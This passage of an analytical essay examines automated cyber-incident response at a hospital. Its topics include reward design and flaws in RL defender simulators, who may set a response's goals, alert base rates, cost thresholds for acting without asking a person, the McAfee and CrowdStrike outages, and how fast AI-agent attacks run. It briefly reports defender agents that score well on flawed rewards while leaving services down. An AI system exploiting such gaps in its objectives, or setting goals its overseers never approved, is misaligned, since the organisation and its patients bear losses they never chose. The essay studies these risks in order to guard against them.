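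The best-known simulator is CybORG, which hosts a series of public contests called the CAGE challenges. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the reward for an early version:

| Event | Points for the defender |
|---|---|
| Attacker has administrator access to an ordinary computer | −0.1 per turn |
| Attacker has administrator access to a server | −1 per turn |
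| Attacker disrupts the operational server | −10 |
| Defender restores any machine to a clean state | −1 |

These figures determine how the agent weighs one loss against another. Restoring a machine carries the same penalty as leaving an ordinary computer under the attacker's control for ten turns. So if fewer than ten turns remain and the attacker can't spread from that computer, the agent scores best by leaving it alone. The penalty for a restore is also the same for every machine, so if the hospital trained a defender on this table, the defender would be penalized no more for wiping the ordering server than for wiping a laptop in the gift shop.

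The agent has no access to the table. *FOE-Dreamer* stresses that its defender receives only the total score, not how much of it comes from harm done by the attacker and how much from disruption to users. Losing a point because a doctor's session dropped therefore affects its training in the same way as losing a point to the attacker.

Booker and Musman, whose planner at MITRE weighs the cost of resetting machines against the loss of a target, put the goals in more directly. They treat response as a partially observable Markov decision problem, which is a way of planning when the true state of the network is uncertain. The planner needs three main functions:

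- *T(s, a, s′)* is the probability that action *a* moves the network from state *s* to state *s′*.
- *O(s, a, z)* is the probability that the sensors report *z* when action *a* leaves the network in state *s*.
- *R(s, a)* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*.

Because sensor reports are sometimes wrong, the planner assigns a probability to each possible state, updates the probabilities after every report, and looks for the actions with the highest expected total reward.

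*T* and *O* describe the world, so people can use evidence to correct them. If the model has a sensor missing one attack in ten and the sensor actually misses three, someone can change the figure. *R* represents which losses the users would rather bear, so sensor data can't correct it in the same way.

In one of Booker and Musman's simulations, an attacker uses a stolen account to reach a file server. The planner restores the server, which removes the attacker, but the account still works, so the attacker can return. When the researchers also let the planner disable accounts, it prefers to do that because it ends the attack, provided that disabling accounts is not too costly. At the hospital, the stolen account might be the one the ordering system uses to reach the drug database, and disabling it would stop every prescription. The planner would account for this only if someone had entered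 the cost.

### Scoring well while defending badly

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) describes the general goal of network defence as keeping a system able to meet its users' demands while its machines stay uncompromised. At the hospital those two aims conflict, and the description doesn't state how much of one to give up for the other. The paper also warns that a badly specified reward can produce an agent that appears successful but fails to defend anything.

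A defender can look successful while the service it protects is down. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches between teams of AI agents, using a tool that several of them had helped to build. Each team had fifteen minutes to defend one machine and attack its opponent's identical machine. The prompts forbade denial-of-service attacks and the destruction of systems. Of the 46 teams, 25 (54.3%) patched at least one vulnerability, but only 11 (23.9%) did so and also kept their services fully available. In one match both defenders patched their machines, but one received only 50 of a possible 200 points for availability and the other received none.

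Balassone and colleagues report that the defenders often changed settings that weren't vulnerable, such as those for remote login, and lost availability points for it. A few teams that patched nothing also lost points, so patching wasn't the only cause. The measure was at fault because it counted a defender as successful whether or not anyone could still use the machine. The agents hadn't learned to exploit it, since nobody had trained them to maximise the number of patches. By the same measure, the hospital's agent would succeed if it fixed the vulnerability but left the wards without an ordering system.

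Rewards used in training have had similar gaps. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that in the second CAGE challenge only certain types of exploit reliably triggered the reward signal, so an agent had less reason to learn to stop the others. In CAGE 4, the version that Rice and colleagues audited, the simulator deducts one point for every order to restore a machine, a penalty that the published reward tables omit. This penalty accounts for 41.4% of the points that one leading defender, KEEP, loses in the standard setting. The simulator also discards any order that reaches an agent still busy with an earlier one, but applies the penalty anyway. When Rice and colleagues had a hand-written rule supervise KEEP and send its orders immediately, the rule cleaned up more compromised machines than KEEP did alone but scored 333 points lower, almost entirely because of the penalty.

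Even a reward without errors can embody a choice that an organisation would reject. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained some agents on the standard CAGE 2 reward and others on a much simpler one, which gave a point for each step in which the attacker held nothing beyond the least important part of the network. The averages per simulated attack were:

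| | Standard reward | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gains high privileges on operational machines | 8.12 | 0.33 |
| Attacker gains high privileges on enterprise machines | 21.80 | 1.31 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Bates and colleagues consider the simple reward better aligned with the aims of network security because the agent trained with it kept the attacker mostly on machines that matter little. But that agent also let the attacker disrupt the key server about nine times as often. If that server handled a hospital's drug orders, the hospital's board might well prefer the agent that Bates and colleagues ranked lower.

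Designers can fix the faults they find. In CAGE 4, the defender loses points whenever a simulated user can't work, whichever side caused the disruption (*Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, 2025). In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) test agents that repair ordinary outages. They check each repair under continuing traffic and again after a restart or a repeat of the fault, which catches shortcuts such as emptying a queue or switching off traffic. Each of these measures guards against a shortcut that someone has already thought of.

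But people wrote all these faulty objectives, so they are poor evidence that people write better goals than machines would. They do show that nobody should treat a written objective as final. Somebody has to compare the results with what the organisation wanted and change the objective if they don't match. A capable model might be the first to notice the problem, but it would still be comparing the results with what the people concerned wanted.

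### Who may impose the loss

Whatever the hospital does, someone who had no part in the decision may suffer. A patient may wait an extra hour for a blood result, or a former patient may find her psychiatric history for sale. Even good defences harm bystanders. Every strategy tested in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) blocked some legitimate traffic, as expected when ordinary clients set off false alarms.

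Having standing means being entitled to make such a choice for other people and being accountable to them for it. The hospital's board has standing, within limits, because it is responsible for both the patients and their records. Patients can complain to the board, sue the hospital or press for new directors, but these measures would have little effect on a program. Being right more often doesn't give a program standing either. A surgeon may know better than a patient whether an operation is worth the risk, but still needs the patient's consent.

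Being human doesn't in itself give someone the right to set the goals of a response. A contractor who watches alerts for forty companies has no more right than the software to decide that a hospital patient should wait. Any authority she has comes from the hospital, which can put the same authority into a rule. Similarly, a circuit breaker cuts the power automatically, and people accept this because those who installed it are responsible for it. The claim that humans must set the goals therefore requires someone with the authority to choose which losses the hospital will impose, but it doesn't require anyone to approve a shutdown when it happens.

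A legislature could one day give a machine the right to make such choices. People would still have decided to grant that right and on what terms, but the machine would then be setting goals legitimately. The claim about standing therefore depends on present institutions.

### Setting the goals once

If the board can choose in advance, perhaps it needs to choose only once, because many apparent changes of goal are only changes in the facts. Shutting down the ordering system does less harm on a quiet night than after a motorway crash, but the board hasn't changed its mind about how much a delayed blood test matters. A rule with conditions can cover both nights, and software can check which condition applies.

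Other changes fall outside any condition the board thought of. The hospital might take over a clinic for victims of domestic violence, and leaking their addresses would be far more dangerous than leaking most medical records. Attackers can also learn a fixed goal and exploit it. If a gang discovers that the hospital never shuts down its ordering system at night, it can copy data from that system then. Software could warn the board that its rule no longer fits, but if the software revised the rule itself, it would no longer be following fixed goals that people had set.

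### Reading goals from past decisions

A machine could infer what the hospital values from its earlier decisions and written policies instead of asking the board. One form of this, *inverse reinforcement learning*, works back from behaviour to a reward that would explain it, but very different values can explain the same behaviour.

Suppose the logs contain twenty earlier alerts about the ordering server, and the analyst on duty left it running every time. If the analyst followed the rule from the example of the hospital and the shop, each entry in the log shows only that she thought the probability of a real attack, *p*, was below *C/L*, the cost of isolating divided by the loss averted. At least two explanations fit:

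| | She prizes uninterrupted care | She distrusts the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability she gave each alert | 5% | 1% |
| Threshold she applied (*C/L*) | 20% | 2% |
| What she did on all twenty nights | Left it running | Left it running |
| What her values imply if *p* is 10% tonight | Leave it running | Shut it down |

Twenty more nights of the same kind wouldn't settle which explanation is right. The analyst may also have lacked the authority to shut anything down, in which case the log is not evidence of her values. Mathematically, even a reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in a 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. An observer can infer what someone wants from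 what they do only by assuming something about how well they pursue it.

People often make such assumptions about each other, and the assumptions mostly work. A language model trained on a great deal of text about hospitals could reasonably infer that this one values a patient's life above a laptop. Inference may therefore be good enough for most alerts. It is least reliable for close choices, such as the one about the ordering system, because a small error about the hospital's values then reverses the decision.

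Written policies help if they cover the case, but often they don't. Past decisions may also have been wrong. If a hospital has ignored the interests of former patients for years, a machine that perfectly infers the hospital's goals from its past decisions will ignore those interests too.

### Asking instead of guessing

Software could avoid much of this problem by asking people for their preferences. It might ask the board in advance how many patient records would have to be at risk before the board would shut down ordering for four hours. If the board says 50,000, the software can treat a four-hour shutdown as equal to losing 50,000 records. Suppose a suspected theft would take 100,000 records. If the software estimates an 80% probability that the theft is real, the expected loss is 80,000 records and it should shut ordering down. At 40%, the expected loss is 40,000 and it should leave ordering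 on.

Asking people separates what they value from what they believe about the alerts, which can't be done from the logs. A machine can skip questions whose answers wouldn't change any decision, and it can show people what their answers would lead to. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) compares several defenders in the same simulated attack under different sets of weights, one of which puts the availability of resources first. A hospital could run a similar comparison before choosing its own weights.

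But people can answer only the questions they are asked, and they may not know what they would want in a situation they have never faced. Their answers may also depend on the wording. A director asked about "100,000 stolen records" may answer differently from one asked about "a four-hour delay to cancer tests", though both questions concern the same night. Asking people also leaves open whom to ask, since the medical director and the privacy officer will give different figures, and the patients may give a third.

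If the machine asks the board what a response should achieve and follows its answers, the board has still set the goals, and the machine has helped it to state them.

### Muddled boards and better drafts

A sceptic might reply that human goals aren't worth protecting, because directors contradict themselves and change their minds under pressure. Hospital directors who told auditors in June that patient care comes first may want every system switched off when a journalist calls at three in the morning. Software would keep to the June decision more reliably.

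That is a good reason to make decisions in advance and let software carry them out, but a much weaker reason to let software choose the goals. If the directors' wishes are too muddled to guide a person, software has no clearer evidence from which to infer goals, and any way of resolving the contradictions favours somebody. Changing one's mind under pressure is not always a mistake, either. A director who learns during the attack that the records include the addresses of people in hiding has a good reason to switch the system off, even if the June policy says otherwise.

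An AI might still write a better risk appetite than the board could. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) tests a similar idea in simulation, comparing defenders trained on rewards designed with a language model against a baseline guided by human experts. It evaluates the rewards by which actions the defenders chose and how well they did against different attackers. Neither measure would show whether the rewards reflect the losses a particular organisation is willing to bear.

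A hospital can improve its risk appetite in two ways. It can use better estimates of facts such as how long the wards can manage on paper or how often a theft of records leads to fraud. Evidence can settle these, and an AI may well estimate them better than the directors. The hospital can also strike a better balance between delayed treatment and exposed records, judged by whether its directors, and preferably its patients, would accept that balance after thinking it over. An AI can therefore draft the risk appetite, point out where the directors contradict themselves, and propose a way to resolve the contradiction, but the board must adopt the draft before it becomes the hospital's policy.

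The board has to understand the goals it is adopting. If it signs forty pages that nobody has read, it has set the goals in name only, just as an analyst who clicks through 200 prompts an hour makes decisions in name only. The board could instead work through a few hard cases, including the ordering system at night, to see which losses the hospital would accept under the draft.

### Setting goals and approving actions

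The case for human goal-setting rests mostly on two of the four claims. The claim about standing explains why people have to choose which losses to impose, and the claim about incompleteness explains why they have to keep revising the choice. That is an argument against automating goals, and it covers any change to the rates of exchange between losses, even when a vendor calls the change tuning. It leaves open who approves each action, which is a separate matter:

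| | A person approves each action | No person approves each action |
|---|---|---|
| **People set the goals** | An analyst shuts down the ordering system under the board's rule | Software shuts it down under the same rule |
| **A machine sets the goals** | An analyst approves shutdowns that software recommends using weights it chose itself | Software chooses the weights and shuts the system down |

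The argument rules out only the bottom row, including the arrangement in which a person approves everything. An analyst who approves each shutdown is in the loop, but if the software has decided how many stolen records justify delaying a blood test, her approval doesn't make that decision a human one. Booker and Musman's proposal belongs on the top right, since users supply the preferences and the planner may act with people on the loop or out of it.

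It is less clear whether people can set all the goals for a whole incident in advance. If the hospital's software detects the theft, shuts the system down, removes the attacker and restores service, all within terms the board has set, then people have set the goals even though no one handled the incident. But the longer an incident lasts, the more likely it is to raise a question those terms don't cover, such as whether to pay for the return of stolen records. The software would then have to stop and ask someone, or decide for itself which loss the hospital should bear.

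## How uncertainty and the cost of error limit automatic action

Once a hospital's board has decided which losses it would rather accept, software could in principle apply that decision without human approval, but it would often have to act without knowing whether an attack is happening. Some security experts think this uncertainty is reason enough to keep people in charge of the response.

### Automating only what is certain

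In 2017, when many companies were promising to replace incident responders with computers, Schneier wrote in *Security Orchestration for an Uncertain World* that "you can only automate what you're certain about". He argued that automation works in antivirus software, firewalls, patching and login systems because they are right almost all the time and organisations have ways of coping when they are wrong. During an incident, however, nobody has all the facts, and the attacker adapts to what the defender does.

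Schneier therefore preferred *orchestration*, in which computers do the steps they do well and people coordinate the rest. When the medical wholesaler's file server raises its alert on Sunday morning, full automation would disconnect the server. An orchestrated response might collect the logs, phone the handler on call and have the isolation command ready for her to use.

He compared the industry with the US military of the 1990s, which expected satellites, drones and sensors to clear away the fog of war. They brought large advantages, but commanders in Afghanistan and Iraq still had to act without knowing what was going on. The comparison is good evidence that more data doesn't bring certainty. It is weaker evidence that people will always handle the remaining uncertainty better than software, and Schneier didn't claim that they would. He expected computers to become intelligent enough to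 replace people in real-time response eventually, perhaps within our children's lifetimes, and guessed that they would do it by learning to work under uncertainty. (He also had a product to sell, since his own company, by then part of IBM, made a tool for response teams.)

Taken literally, the slogan is too strict. People also have to act without certainty during an incident, and Schneier's own examples aren't certain either. Antivirus software is acceptable because its mistakes are rare and usually do little harm, which is a judgment about costs. The hospital and the shop made the same kind of judgment when they compared the probability of a real attack, *p*, with *C/L*, the cost of isolating divided by the loss averted. The shop's threshold was only 0.4%, so it could rightly isolate its server while believing that there was probably nothing wrong.

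The shop only needs to know whether *p* is above or below its threshold. If it knows only that *p* is between 1% and 90%, it should still isolate, because that whole range is above its threshold. A hospital that can only place *p* between 5% and 40% cannot tell whether to isolate, because its threshold of 20% falls inside that range.

Uncertainty can even be a reason to automate. Booker and Musman worked out the best policy for their four-machine network with only sixteen possible states, assuming a 10% false alarm rate and an attacker who usually waits. The policy included a long chain of steps to deal with the chance that repeated false alarms were hiding a real compromise. Some other cases needed policies with more than 100,000 decision points. Booker and Musman think policies this subtle are probably beyond a person who has to decide quickly. But they gave their planner the sensors' error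 rates and the attacker's behavior, which a defender on a real network has to estimate.

### Why most alerts are false

Estimating *p* is harder than it looks. Suppose a company records 1,000,000 events a day, 20 of them malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and falsely flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Events per day | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 20 | about 20 |
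| Harmless | 999,980 | about 1,000 |

Only about 2% of the alerts are real. Many people would guess a far higher figure for a detector that catches 99% of attacks because they overlook how rare attacks are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the problem for a small site with a couple of dozen users. He assumed a million log records a day and two attacks that each touched ten records, which gives the same 20 in a million. If *b* is the share of events that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false alarm rate, then the probability that an alert is real is

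*p* = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Because *b* is tiny, the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on the false alarm rate, *f*. Raising the company's detection rate from 99% to 100% would add one real alert every five days, while halving its false alarm rate would remove 500 false alerts every day. Axelsson calculated that even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be real.

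Axelsson also worried about how operators would respond to false alarms. No one had run experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He expected everyone to ignore the alarm if only 2% of its warnings were real.

These figures describe raw alerts, and a sensible responder checks further before isolating a server. If a second test confirms 90% of the real alerts and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones, about 18 real alerts and 100 false ones remain, and *p* rises to 15%. A third test of the same quality leaves about 16 real and 10 false, raising *p* to about 60%. Software can run such tests in seconds, so a low base rate doesn't by itself rule out automatic action.

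But the calculation assumes that the tests make independent mistakes. If one test flags a nightly backup as ransomware, the others may too. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues for analysing false alarms as deeply as real detections. If a team learned that backups caused half of its false alarms, it could write a test that recognises backups. The extra tests in the calculation also discard four of the twenty malicious events. How sensitive to make a detector therefore depends on how its alerts are handled, and Yue and Çakanyildirim (2007) model the two choices together in *Intrusion Prevention in Information Systems*.

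The number of alerts also matters. An alert with a 2% chance of being real is above the shop's 0.4% threshold, but if the shop isolated a machine 1,000 times a day, its whole network would soon be offline. The threshold is calculated as if each alert were the only one. With many alerts, *C* has to be the cost of one *more* isolation, which grows as more of the business goes offline.

### Acting at once or asking first

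An organisation can also ask someone before deciding whether to isolate a server or leave it alone. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies that include another option, waiting, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring every signal makes the detector useless.

Waiting is risky because the attack may finish before the answer comes. Call the chance of that *q*, assuming the attack is real. Suppose for now that the person always gives the right answer, and that isolating the server in time prevents the whole loss. Acting at once costs *C*, whether or not there is an attack. Waiting costs nothing if the alert is false, because the server stays connected. If the alert is real, waiting costs *L* when the answer comes too late and *C* when it comes in time. The expected costs are:

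- acting at once: *C*
- waiting for an answer: *p*[*qL* + (1 − *q*)*C*]

Waiting is cheaper when *q* is below *C*(1 − *p*) / [*p*(*L* − *C*)].

For the shop, with *C* at 2,000, *L* at 500,000 and *p* at 5%, that limit is about 7.6%. If there is a 5% chance that the attack finishes first, waiting costs 1,345 on average, which is less than *C*, so the shop should ask. At 10%, waiting costs 2,590, which is more than *C*, so the shop should isolate the server immediately.

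If *p* is 5%, the hospital, where *C* is 400,000 and *L* is 2,000,000, should always ask before isolating. Even if the answer were certain to come too late, the expected loss would be 100,000, a quarter of the cost of isolation, so the speed of an attack doesn't justify cutting off the operating theatres on such weak evidence. With stronger evidence, at *p* = 60%, the hospital should wait for an answer only if *q* is below about 17%.

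The same formula gives the probability above which software should act without asking, *C* / [*qL* + (1 − *q*)*C*]:

| Chance that the answer comes too late (*q*) | Hospital acts without asking above | Shop acts without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 71% | 3.9% |
| 25% | 50% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 33% | 0.8% |
| 100% | 20% | 0.4% |

The top row is Schneier's rule. If a person could always answer correctly and instantly, there would be no reason to act automatically without certainty. The bottom row is the plain *C/L* threshold, which applies when nobody can answer in time. Real cases fall between these, depending on how quickly attackers move and how quickly the organisation can reach someone authorised to answer. For the shop, even a small risk of delay lowers the threshold from 100% to a few per cent.

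People also give wrong answers. Suppose the analyst misses 20% of real attacks but never orders a needless isolation. For the shop at *p* = 5%, asking her then costs

0.05 × (0.2 × 500,000 + 0.8 × 2,000) = 5,080

even if she answers instantly, against 2,000 for acting at once. The shop does better without her. The hospital should still ask her at *p* = 5%, where her mistakes bring the cost of asking to only 36,000. At 60%, asking costs 432,000 and isolating costs 400,000, so the hospital should act. A missed attack and a late answer do the same damage, which is why the limits on *q* apply equally to the miss rate of an analyst who answers instantly. For the shop she would have to miss fewer than about 7.6% of real attacks.

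An organisation can estimate how many attacks its analysts miss by planting harmless test attacks among the night's alerts, and it can time how long the analysts take to answer. It should also count their pay. If each review costs 50, reviewing 1,000 alerts a day costs 50,000. At that price, the best choice for many alerts about unimportant machines is to let software close the case without asking anyone.

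### Cost rules in the research literature

Researchers were building cost comparisons into automatic response well before Schneier wrote his essay. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) gave each type of attack a damage cost and a response cost. An attack that gains full control of a machine from outside has a damage cost of 100 points and a response cost of 60. A simple scan for weak points has a damage cost of only 2 and a response cost of 5, so the system should just log it. The points also depend on the target, with a firewall counting five times as much as an ordinary Windows computer.

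They tested the rule on recorded traffic from a simulated military network into which other researchers had injected attacks. Never responding would have cost 38,256 points, and a perfect detector that followed the cost rule would have cost 24,046. When six versions of their detector responded to every attack they detected, the total cost was between 27,105 and 28,255 points. With the cost rule, it fell to between 24,646 and 25,776, a saving of around 9%. The detectors were no more accurate than before, so the whole saving came from not responding to low-cost attacks.

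Lee and colleagues' rule compares damage cost with response cost as if the detector were always right. They penalize false alarms when they score a detector, because cutting off a legitimate user can do as much harm as an attack that knocks out the service, but the penalty plays no part in the decision whether to respond. If an attack has a damage cost of 50 and a response cost of 40, the rule always triggers a response. But if the alert has only a 60% chance of being correct, the expected damage is 30 and the response isn't worth it. Their detectors misclassified fewer than 0.2% of events in the test, so ignoring uncertainty may have mattered little there, but it would matter more on a network where most alerts are false.

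Also in 2002, Toth and Kruegel criticised automatic systems that used a fixed table to match each type of attack with a response, because such a table is inflexible. Changing a firewall rule may cut off legitimate users along with the attacker, and a fixed table doesn't account for the dependencies between services that affect how many users lose access.

*A Cost-Sensitive Model for Preemptive Intrusion Response Systems* (Stakhanova, Basu and Wong, 2007) describes a system that can act before an intrusion has run its course. The system compares the cost of a response with the damage the intrusion would do if nobody dealt with it, and adjusts its choices according to whether earlier responses succeeded. But success is hard to judge when a system acts early. If software isolates one server just before an attack and another because a backup job looked like an attack, the two may look the same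 the next morning, with no files encrypted on either. Unless someone investigates, the system could count both as successes.

All these methods need numbers, and Lee and colleagues warned that trying to express every cost in dollars usually produces misleading results. They recommended ranking costs relative to each other and revising them as the organisation changes. Relative costs are often good enough for the shop, where *C* could be ten times too low without changing the decision at *p* = 5%. They are less reliable for a hospital with *p* close to its threshold, where a small error could change the decision.

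### Actions that can be undone

An organisation can often isolate a machine, have a person check the alert, and reconnect the machine if the alert was false. A mistaken isolation then causes only a short interruption. The formula for waiting leaves out this possibility because it counts the harm from isolation as a single amount, incurred in full.

Suppose someone can check the hospital's server in ten minutes, and that ten minutes offline delays operations without cancelling any, at a cost of 15,000. If the alert is real, the server stays isolated and the hospital pays the full 400,000. At *p* = 5%, isolating first and asking afterwards costs

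0.05 × 400,000 + 0.95 × 15,000 = 34,250

on average. Asking first costs 20,000 plus 80,000 times *q*. So isolating first is better once *q* is above about 18%, even though this hospital should never choose a full isolation at once on such weak evidence. A quick way back lets software act on alerts that would otherwise have to wait for a person.

Whether an action is reversible depends on its consequences as well as on whether the software can undo it. Staff can reconnect a server in seconds, but a patient whose operation was cancelled while it was offline has still missed the operation. Some actions are easy to undo only for the first few minutes. If the ordering system goes offline, the wards may cope until the next round of medication is due, but after that every further minute carries a risk to patients.

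People must also still be able to reverse an automatic action after it takes effect. If software disables the administrators' accounts because one of them looks stolen, nobody may be able to log in and re-enable them. A careful designer would keep a separate emergency account, or make the measure expire after ten minutes unless someone renews it. But if nobody responds to the alert, an attacker can wait for the measure to expire.

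### Attackers who trigger the defences

An attacker who knows how a defence reacts can trigger it deliberately to cause harm. Many login systems lock an account after several failed attempts, so anyone who knows a doctor's username can lock her out by entering wrong passwords.

Automatic blocking can also shut out legitimate users. In *Re: Cisco PIX firwalls*, a post to the mailing list of the intrusion detector Snort, a self-described newbie called counter.spy (2002) had liked the idea of automatic responses until trying some out. One product blocked the address of any apparent attacker for half an hour. Because the source address of network traffic can be forged, an attacker could fake attacks from the administrators' addresses and keep them from connecting to their own machines.

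Attackers can make the estimate of *p* unreliable by deliberately provoking a response. The hospital may have learned from experience that 60% of a certain kind of alert are real, but nobody was faking those alerts at the time. Once a gang discovers that this alert takes the server offline, it can trigger the alert whenever it likes. Each isolation costs the hospital 400,000 and a successful attack would cost 2,000,000, so five false isolations would cost as much as the attack, compared with 250 for the shop.

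Putting a person in the loop doesn't remove the problem, because attackers can wear people down too. Axelsson mentions old advice that burglars should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. Lee and colleagues describe response teams that receive so many reports that they have to raise their thresholds, and so ignore real attacks. A flood of fake alerts could mislead software or wear down an analyst, depending on which receives it.

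The hospital can partly address this problem by requiring evidence that is hard to fake from outside, such as a program rewriting files on the server. It can also limit how many machines software may isolate in an hour and bring in a person when the software reaches the limit. This caps the damage an attacker can do by provoking isolations, but it also helps an attacker whose ransomware really is spreading to fifty machines at once. A list of machines that software may never isolate has a similar drawback, because it gives an intruder a safe place to work from.

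### Two failures of automatic protection

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers a routine update to the descriptions its software uses to recognise viruses. On computers running one version of Windows XP, the software then mistook svchost.exe, a program that Windows needs, for a virus and removed it. The computers lost their network connections and many restarted repeatedly. McAfee estimated that the error affected less than 0.5 per cent of its business customers, but the Associated Press reported that 8,000 of the 25,000 computers at the University of Michigan's medical school had crashed. It also reported that about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals had postponed elective surgery and turned away emergency patients without traumatic injuries.

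This automatic response to a false alarm came from antivirus software, one of the areas where Schneier considered automation safe. He described such systems as right almost all the time, and that may well have been true of McAfee's. But an average error rate doesn't show whether mistakes are scattered or happen together. Hardly anyone will notice if antivirus software wrongly removes one file in a billion, as long as the files are unrelated, whereas removing a file that every computer of a certain kind needs can stop a whole hospital from working in a morning. Quarantine is normally easy to undo, but these computers had lost the connection they needed to receive a correction, so technicians often had to repair them one at a time.

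Requiring a person to approve each removal probably wouldn't have helped much. A nurse who saw a McAfee virus alert would almost certainly have agreed to remove the virus, and so would most security analysts. It would have been more useful for McAfee to test the update on that version of Windows before releasing it.

The second failure, on 19 July 2024, was much larger. The security company CrowdStrike automatically sent a faulty update to the software it runs on customers' Windows machines. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update relied on 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had by then crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, which was less than 1% of all Windows machines but included many used to run airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air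 Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

The CrowdStrike crash came from a faulty update and involved no judgement about an attack, so having an analyst approve every isolation would not have prevented it. People sometimes cite the crash as a warning against automated response, but it is better evidence of how hard recovery can be. Withdrawing the update protected machines that hadn't yet received it, but many that had already crashed couldn't start up properly to fetch a correction, and staff had to delete the faulty file by hand. Security software of this kind needs deep access to a computer to stop attacks, and an automated responder with the same access could fail in the same way, however good its judgement about alerts.

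The damage figures also leave out the attacks that automatic updates stopped in the years between failures. Those attacks are much harder to count than cancelled flights, but a count is needed to judge whether the updates are worth having. CrowdStrike responded by keeping the updates automatic, releasing them in stages and giving customers more control over when they arrive. An organisation could introduce a new isolation rule the same way, testing it on fifty laptops before extending it to servers. Until the rule reaches the servers, they remain exposed to the attack it was written to stop.

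## Whether attacks are too fast for human decisions

Asking a person before acting makes sense only if the answer is likely to come in time. Many people in the security industry now think it won't. Their argument goes like this:

1. Attacks run by AI agents can finish within minutes.
2. People need longer than that to notice an attack, understand it and decide what to do.
3. A decision that comes after the attack has finished is worthless.
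4. So machines must make the decisions.

Mytton, chief executive of the security company Arcjet, similarly concludes in *Why human speed defense has failed* that defence has to run at the same speed as the attack.

Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory and colleagues in a NATO research group made a military version of the argument in 2018, in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture*. They expected enemy malware to get into the computers of vehicles and weapons on the battlefield. A vehicle's crew has no security analyst, and the enemy may be jamming the link to specialists elsewhere. So a software agent on the vehicle's computer has to find the malware, plan a response and carry it out, often when human control is impossible.

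This version of the argument depends on isolation as well as speed. A crew that can't reach headquarters won't get an answer even if the question could wait until morning, whereas a hospital can usually phone someone. Kott and colleagues also wanted their agent to act alone only within limits set by people. Rules of engagement would govern destructive actions, such as deleting software, and the agent would take them only on its own computer.

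### How fast attacks are

The most quoted measure of attack speed is breakout time, the time from an attacker's first access to movement onto another machine. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds. SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one of CrowdStrike's cases, data theft began within four minutes of the break-in.

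CrowdStrike's 2018 report gave an average of 1 hour 58 minutes, so the time appears to have fallen by three quarters, though not steadily. The next year's report gave 4 hours 37 minutes, an average that covered state spies as well as criminals. CrowdStrike also sells automated defence, and it calculates these averages from intrusions it observed itself, so outsiders can't easily check them.

Breakout time, even when accurate, measures only an early stage of an attack. An intruder who reaches a second machine after 29 minutes may still need hours to find anything worth stealing. The average also excludes intruders stopped on the first machine, because they never broke out.

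Reports of particular attacks by AI agents give a much wider range of times. In November 2026, David Kennedy, founder of the security firm TrustedSec, told CNN about the fastest complete attack among them, which took 14 minutes. According to IBTimes UK's *Living on Borrowed Time*, he said that more than 30 types of agent had probed a company's systems at once. The attackers logged in with valid usernames and passwords, bypassed the second login check through a flaw in the company's application, copied a large amount of data and encrypted the file system. Nobody has independently verified this account, and Kennedy didn't name the company. His firm sells round-the-clock monitoring, and Freedom Bunker's *Ex-NSA Hacker Says AI ‘Agent Swarm’ Gutted A Company In 14 Minutes* (2026) reports that the victim had not bought it.

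Freedom Bunker also gives two slower figures, both secondhand. One is from an FBI warning about ARTEX, a Chinese-built hacking framework. The other is from Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, which in September described an intruder using agents to work through a company's network. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* discusses a case from Microsoft and warns that one case is not a statistic. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, from Tenable, another security vendor, describes a July campaign against the Taiwanese government.

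| Source of the figure | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 5 minutes | From searching public code for leaked credentials to extracting secrets from a cloud service |
| TrustedSec's founder | 14 minutes | From break-in to encrypted files |
| FBI, on ARTEX | Under 3 hours | From first targeting a victim to privileged access |
| Unit 42 | About 10 hours or less | Working through a company's network |
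| Tenable | 4 days | A whole campaign against government systems |

These times start and stop at different points, so averaging them would be misleading. The July intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face also lasted about four days, according to SANS, a security training organisation. Unit 42 estimated that human testers would have needed about two weeks for the work the intruder in its case did in ten hours. Two weeks is 80 working hours, or 336 hours around the clock, so by that estimate the agents were about 8 to 34 times as fast.

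The first premise is therefore true of some attacks. How many is unknown, and the fastest ones probably get the most publicity.

### The breach at the Dutch institute

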